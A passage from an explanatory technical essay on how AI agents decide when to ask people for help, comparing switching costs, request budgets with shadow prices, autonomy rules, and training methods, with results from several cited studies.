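A system can also learn when to switch without estimating probabilities. It tries different choices, with a penalty for each switch, and adjusts its policy according to the total result. This approach has been used in research on *options*, which are skills with their own policy and a rule for when to stop, such as driving to the next junction. A system that learns its own stopping rules may end up stopping after almost every step, which makes longer skills pointless. In 2018, Harb, Bacon, Klissarov and Precup added a penalty, called a deliberation cost, for stopping one option and choosing again. Switching is then worthwhile only if the alternative is better by more than the penalty. This is another form of hysteresis, with thresholds learned from experience.

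*All Language Models Large and Small* (Chen, Du and Mguni, 2024) applies a similar idea to a pair of language models. In its method, LONDI, a small model handles most steps of a task, and a large model that is more capable but uses more computing power handles the rest. A third program, the Switcher, decides which model should act at each step. It learns by trial and error, and it loses a fixed amount of reward each time it activates the large model but none when it goes back to the small one.

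The "switching cost" is mostly a charge for using the large model, rather than for switching to it. In the formula that the Switcher maximizes, the charge applies at every step for which it selects the large model, even if that model was already active. Two calls in a row therefore incur the same total charge as two calls far apart. The Switcher also doesn't take into account which model was previously active. In the experiments, the large model could stay active by chance for further steps without a new decision, which encouraged longer runs but didn't depend on the charge.

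In one test, the models had to find the longest-lived and then the shortest-lived animal in a simulated house described in text. The table shows the average score for different charges.

| Charge per activation | Score |
|---|---|
| Large model only | 77.6 |
| 0.1 | 76.5 |
| 0.2 | 73.3 |
| 0.3 | 49.6 |
| 0.4 | 43.3 |
| Small model only | 43.2 |

Raising the charge from 0.2 to 0.3 cut the score by about a third, an abrupt drop of the kind expected from the earlier break-even calculations. The decline was more gradual on a set of tasks in a simulated grid of rooms, probably because the large model helped more on some tasks than on others.

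Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the right charge can be hard to find, so they built a second version in which the designer sets a maximum number of calls and the Switcher tracks how many remain. This version gave the following results on the animal task.

| Calls allowed | Average calls made | Score | Computing used (large model only = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (small model only) | 0 | 43.3 | 78 |
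| 1 | 0.83 | 65.7 | 83 |
| 2 | 1.72 | 70.6 | 85 |
| 3 | 2.82 | 72.3 | 88 |
| 5 | 4.87 | 76.5 | 95 |
| Large model only | 5 | 77.6 | 100 |

The first call to the large model helped most, raising the score by 22.4 points. Using the large model throughout added only another 11.9. Learning when to call it also helped. With half as many calls as the large model alone would make, LONDI averaged 0.72 on a wider set of tasks in the same simulated house, compared with 0.44 for a policy that called the large model at random. The savings in computing were modest, because even the small model alone used 78% as much as the large one.

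The models in these tests, Flan-T5-small and Flan-T5-large, were already old in 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The problem is also easier with a large model than with a human expert, because the model answers immediately and repeated calls don't cause fatigue or inattention.

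## Should asking be priced, or limited by rules and budgets?

So far, requests and switches have had a price, which the planner weighs against every other cost. A designer could instead write a rule that forbids certain levels of autonomy in certain states. Another option is a budget that limits how often the system asks, or how often it fails to ask when help would have mattered.

Pricing each question lets the system ask more on a day with many hard decisions and less on a quiet one, without anyone changing a setting. A rule holds even when the system has misjudged the danger, and an inspector can check whether the system followed it. A budget suits people who know how many interruptions they can tolerate but can't put a price on each one. *Multi-Step Bayesian Optimization for One-Dimensional Feasibility Determination* (2016) likewise notes that it is sometimes easier to allow a fixed number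 of costly measurements than to work out a suitable cost for each.

### The price inside a budget

The road example shows that prices and budgets are closely related. Suppose acting alone on a hard step costs 6, a round trip between levels also costs 6, and the road stays the same from one step to the next 90% of the time. Suppose also that the designer limits the number of requests instead of charging for them.

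| Policy | Requests per step | Cost per step, apart from requests |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 3 |
| Ask when the road is hard | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Always ask | 1 | 0 |

Going from the first policy to the second takes 0.5 more requests per step and saves 2.7, or 5.4 per request. Going from the second to the third takes another 0.5 and saves only 0.3, or 0.6 per request. With a budget below 0.5 requests per step, allowing one more request is therefore worth 5.4. This value is the budget's *Lagrange multiplier*, or shadow price. It falls to 0.6 for budgets between 0.5 and 1, and to zero above 1, where the budget no longer limits requests.

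A planner with no budget but a price on each request would choose among the same three policies. It would always ask at any price below 0.6, ask only on hard steps at prices between 0.6 and 5.4, and never ask above that. In general, the planner minimizes

$$C(\pi)+\lambda\,\big(R(\pi)-B\big)$$

where *C* is the cost of policy π apart from requests, *R* its number of requests per step, *B* the budget and λ the multiplier. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011) shows that, with the right multiplier, the ordinary Bellman equation applies once each step includes this extra term, and it interprets the multipliers as prices.

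Suppose the budget is 0.3 requests per step. No price produces that rate, because the planner jumps from 0.5 requests to none as the price passes 5.4. The best policy that depends only on the present state has to randomise, for example by tossing a weighted coin at the start of each hard stretch and asking throughout 60% of them. This costs 1.38 per step. *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints* (2024) proves that a sensor with a limit on its transmissions can act optimally by randomly mixing at most two deterministic policies. With *N* budgets, a mixture of *N* + 1 policies is enough, according to *Discounted continuous-time constrained Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (2012).

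When switching has a cost, it matters how often the system tosses the coin. If the car tosses it on every hard step, it still asks 0.3 times per step, but the cost rises from 1.38 to 2.03 because the car keeps changing level in the middle of a stretch. Randomising may also be hard to defend to somebody who was hurt on a stretch where the coin came up "act alone". A car with a counter could make the same number of requests without randomising, by asking on three of every five hard stretches.

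All of this concerns a budget on the average. An average of 30 requests a day allows 10 on Monday and 50 on Tuesday. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (2026) notes that the price corresponds to a budget on expected cost, and that a strict cap can give a worse result. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) likewise notes that a limit on expected cost doesn't directly require each request to stay within budget.

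Under a strict cap, whether a question is worth asking depends on how many are left. Suppose an agent has one question left and two decisions to make. An answer would save 4 on the present decision, and either 10 or nothing, with equal chances, on the next. Keeping the question is worth 5 on average, so the agent should make the present decision alone. With two questions left, it should ask now. A planner therefore has to store the number of remaining questions in its state, just as it stores the previous level of autonomy.

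### What a rule can do that a price can't

In competence-aware systems, the autonomy profile κ contains the rules. It removes forbidden levels before the planner compares any costs.

A switching cost makes a system more likely to stay at its current level of autonomy, even when that level is dangerous. Suppose a car is driving unsupervised and reaches two risky steps at the end of its trip. Each step has an expected cost of 20 if the car acts alone and 2 if it asks. If switching to approval costs 40, asking costs 44 in total and acting alone costs 40, so the planner carries on alone. Without the switching cost, which the designer added to protect the driver from interruptions, the car would have asked and avoided the risk.

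The designer could add a charge of 5 for each unsupervised step in this place. Acting alone would then cost 50, and the car would ask. But if somebody later raised the switching cost to 60, asking would cost 64 and the car would go back to acting alone. Any finite charge works only while the other numbers stay within a certain range. If κ excludes unsupervised driving in those two states, the car has to ask at either switching cost. The planner also has the rule in advance, so it can change level earlier, where the change may be easier, or take another route.

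A rule also works when the planner's estimate of the danger is wrong. If the car estimated the expected cost at 1 per step instead of 20, it would have no reason to ask even if switching cost nothing. Basich and colleagues give the example of black ice on a sidewalk, which a robot's sensors may be unable to detect. The robot can't sensibly estimate the cost of a danger it can't detect, but a person can forbid it to go out alone in freezing weather.

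Basich and colleagues note that a system with an exact model of human feedback may not need the rules in κ if the person always stops it from breaking a legal or ethical limit. Leaving κ out shifts the work of preventing violations from the designer to the operator. Relying on the operator looks unwise for any action that could do serious harm, given the experiment in which paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

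### When a rule leaves no way to finish

A strict rule applies equally to easy and hard cases. If an agent needs approval for each of 100 actions, and each request costs 2, the approvals cost 200 in total. If three of the actions are harmful, then even with a reviewer who catches them all, the approvals are worthwhile only when the average damage from a harmful action would be more than about 67. The 97 needless requests may also make the reviewer less careful about the other three.

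A rule can also make the task impossible. In a proof by Basich and colleagues, the system must ask before every action and always gets a refusal. Each refusal leaves the system where it was, so it never reaches its goal.

Planning ahead doesn't help such a system. Each attempt has a positive cost, so every policy has an infinite expected total cost and the planner can't rank them. This result depends on the chance of approval being exactly zero. If the person approved 1% of requests, the system would need an average of 100 requests per action, but the expected total cost would be finite.

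Adding full human control solves the problem only if κ permits it when the system needs it. Basich and colleagues' example rules include one that bars a car from driving autonomously in snow and another that bars it from handing control to a drowsy driver. Each rule is sensible alone, but together they would leave a car with a drowsy driver in a snowstorm no permitted level of autonomy. A designer therefore has to check the rules in combination and keep some safe action available in every state, such as pulling over before the snow gets heavy.

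### Limiting missed requests instead

A budget on requests protects the person's time but doesn't limit the damage done when the system fails to ask for help. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that asks for support as rarely as possible while limiting the *missed-support error*. Of all the cases in which support would have materially improved the agent's output, this is the share in which the agent acts alone. Support can be a person's advice, a database query or extra evidence.

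The best policy provably asks whenever the probability that support would help is above a threshold, and it may have to choose at random when the probability is exactly at the threshold. This limit also implies a price for asking. If the threshold is 20%, the policy treats one missed opportunity as being as bad as five requests.

Real agents don't know this probability, and an agent that acts alone never finds out whether support would have helped. The algorithm of Kiyani and colleagues therefore gives each task a score between 0 and 1, and the agent always asks for support if the score reaches the threshold. Below the threshold, the agent still asks with a small probability μ, so that it sometimes learns whether support helps on those tasks too.

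The threshold changes only when the agent asked and the support helped. With a target error of 30%, μ = 0.1 and a step size of 0.05, the threshold rises by 0.015 if the score was above it, so the agent asks a little less. If the score was below it, the threshold falls by 0.3. The fall is much larger because each such case represents about ten similar ones, nine of which the agent would have missed. The algorithm also uses this feedback to improve the score.

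The guarantee makes no assumptions about the tasks or the agent. With probability at least 1 − δ, the missed-support error is at most the target plus

$$2\sqrt{\frac{2\ell}{\mu N}}+\frac{1}{N}\Big(\frac{1}{\eta}+\frac{6+4\ell}{3\mu}\Big)$$

where *N* is the number of cases in which support would have helped, η is the step size and ℓ is the natural logarithm of 4/δ. This is a weak promise for a new system. With η = 0.05, μ = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the extra term is 69 percentage points after 1,000 such cases and still 6 points after 100,000. In the experiments the error settled near its target much sooner.

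Those experiments covered medical diagnosis, questions about tables, household planning and competition mathematics, with Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini. For comparison, each model also decided for itself when to ask, and the table gives some of those results.

| Model and task | Support would have helped | Model asked | Useful support missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, mathematics | 4.2% | 65.4% | 14.3% |
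| Gemini, diagnosis | 34.1% | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| Qwen, diagnosis | 10.6% | 23.4% | 70.8% |
| Qwen, tables | 24.0% | 76.4% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, planning | 61.4% | 48.6% | 46.3% |

In mathematics, Gemini asked for help with about two problems in three, although help would have corrected a wrong answer in only about one in 24. It still didn't ask in one in seven of the cases where help would have corrected its answer. In diagnosis, it asked more often than help was useful, but didn't ask in over half the cases where help would have been useful. A limit on the number of requests wouldn't correct this, because the model was asking for help with the wrong cases.

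Kiyani and colleagues then set the target error for each model and task to the error the model had made when deciding for itself whether to ask, and compared how often each method asked. Scores learned from a numerical representation of the task led to fewer requests than the model's own decisions in all 12 combinations of model and task. Scores that applied a learned correction to the model's own confidence did so in 11. Confidence alone was unreliable and sometimes led to more requests.

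These comparisons show that the method helps the agent ask more efficiently, but not that it is safe, since a target copied from Qwen's diagnoses allows the agent to miss 71% of useful support. The measure also counts every missed opportunity equally, whether asking would have corrected a minor slip or saved a patient's life. The method has no switching cost, so the threshold is the same whether or not the agent asked on the previous task, and a score that hovers around it would make the agent switch back and forth between asking and not asking.

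### Combining prices, budgets and permission

A designer can combine these methods. *Proactive Service Agents*, a September 2026 survey by Tang, Cao and colleagues, puts all three into one decision model, in which the agent can stay silent, ask, assist (for example by offering a draft) or act.

Its reward is the benefit of an action minus weighted costs for interruption, questions, mistakes in execution and loss of privacy. The user or an institution can also set a budget for the running total of each cost. Permission is separate from the reward and the budgets. A ledger records what the user has authorized, for what purpose and until when, and no benefit can justify an action outside it. Only a verified grant or withdrawal of permission changes the ledger, so an agent can't treat a user's habit of accepting suggestions as consent. An agent without permission to act may still be able to ask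 for it.

An action must also pass a risk test, which requires the probability of a severe loss to stay below a set limit. This test is weaker than the ledger because the agent calculates the probability from its own beliefs, so a dangerous action would pass if the agent were unaware of the danger.

The planner turns each budget into a shadow price and subtracts it from the reward along with the weighted costs. If a question has a weight of 2 and its budget adds a shadow price of 3, the agent behaves as though a question had a weight of 5. Raising the weight to 3 lowers the shadow price to 2, so the total stays at 5. A designer who adjusts the weight while the budget is limiting requests will therefore see no change in behavior and may wrongly conclude that the weight doesn't matter.

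Tang and colleagues warn that the price found this way may not keep the agent within its budgets when certain mathematical conditions fail, so someone has to check the totals separately. They offer the model as a language for comparing systems and don't test an agent built on it.

### Models trained to pay for questions

Researchers have trained language models with several kinds of penalty for asking. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, included the penalty in the model's input. The model could ask one question, guess, or answer several interpretations at once. Its reward was accuracy on a scale of 0 to 100, minus the penalty if it asked a question and a separate penalty for each word of its answer. The table shows how often each model asked on AmbigQA, a set of trivia questions, many of them ambiguous.

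| Price per question | Gemma 2 9B, trained | Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed only | Gemini 3 Flash, instructed only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.8% | 23.6% | 33.9% |
| 2 | 42.7% | 34.2% | 29.8% |
| 20 | 18.3% | 49.6% | 22.4% |

The trained model asked less as the price rose, including at prices it hadn't seen in training. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which only had the price explained to it, asked more. Gemini 3 Flash asked only slightly less, and newer models may do better. So writing a price into an agent's instructions doesn't guarantee that the agent will apply it. Even the trained model made the right change in only 45% of the cases where raising the price from 0 to 20 changed the best choice.

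Rajput and Vogelstein (2026), in *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, set a budget for questions and adjusted the price per question during training to meet it. Their model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, wrote programs from descriptions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. After each batch of tasks, the price rose if the model had asked more questions than the budget allowed and fell if it had asked fewer. A message containing three questions counted as three, so the model couldn't lower the total price by bundling them. They trained two models at each of the budgets shown here.

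| Budget (questions per task) | Questions asked | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.86 | 69.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 68.3% and 71.9% |
| 0.75 | 0.78 and 0.72 | 76.1% and 74.8% |
| 1 | 0.86 and 1.07 | 77.8% and 76.4% |

With a budget of 0.75, both models asked fewer questions than the untrained model and passed more tests. The price of asking stayed above zero at the two lower budgets and was about zero above a budget of 1, where extra questions brought no gain. With budgets of 0 and 0.25, the models did worse than the untrained model.

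The training also taught the models to write better programs, so the improvement over the untrained model isn't all due to better questions. Models with the same budget differed by up to 3.6 percentage points, which is more than the difference between budgets of 0.75 and 1. Another language model answered the questions, and every description had a defect, so the experiment couldn't measure how often the models would bother someone whose instructions were clear.

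*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) replaces a flat penalty for asking with a reward that depends on whether the query is ambiguous. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query and loses 0.3 for asking about a clear one or failing to ask about an ambiguous one. On a dataset of queries about financial tables, the 7B model asked about 87% of the ambiguous queries and 26% of the clear ones. Only about 16% of the queries are ambiguous, so roughly six in ten of the model's clarifying questions would have been unnecessary. The method also needs someone to label the training queries as clear or ambiguous.

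A reward can put an unintended price on asking. *PACT* (2026), on household robots, gives a reward of 1 for correctly staying quiet, 1 − *c* for a necessary question, −*c* for an unnecessary one and −1 for missing a necessary one, where *c* is the penalty for asking. If a question is necessary with probability *p*, asking earns *p* − *c* on average and staying quiet earns 1 − 2*p*, so the robot should ask only when *p* is above (1 + *c*)/3. Even if *c* is zero, *p* must be above one in three, because an unnecessary question forfeits the reward for staying quiet. The robot also has a daily limit on questions.

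A softer design penalizes each question only beyond an allowance. Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, trained simulated robots this way to fetch objects from vague instructions. Robots with allowances of up to four questions above the minimum succeeded more often but also asked more. Robots trained to ask nothing did little better than chance.

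### When the price is wrong

Somebody has to choose these numbers. Berant and colleagues suggest inferring prices from users' preferences or feedback, but leave this to future work. The person interrupted may not be the one harmed by a mistake. A driver who sets a high price on being disturbed passes some of the risk to oncoming traffic, which is a good reason for the law to set some limits.

A moderate error in the price may do no harm. In the road example at the start of this section, suppose the true cost of a request is 2. Any price between 0.6 and 5.4 gives the best policy, which costs 1.3 per step. At a price of 0.5, the car asks on every step, which costs 2 per step, and at a price of 6 it never asks, which costs 3. The figure for asking on every step leaves out the effect of constant requests on the driver's attention, so the true cost of setting the price too low may be higher.

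A price that is too low is also easier to notice than one that is too high, because users complain about the requests or turn them off. When the price is too high, the system stays quiet, and as Tang and colleagues point out, a silent system can't observe whether the user needed help. If it learns only from the responses it gets, it may never correct the price. The random requests in Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm can reveal the error, though some of them will interrupt users unnecessarily.
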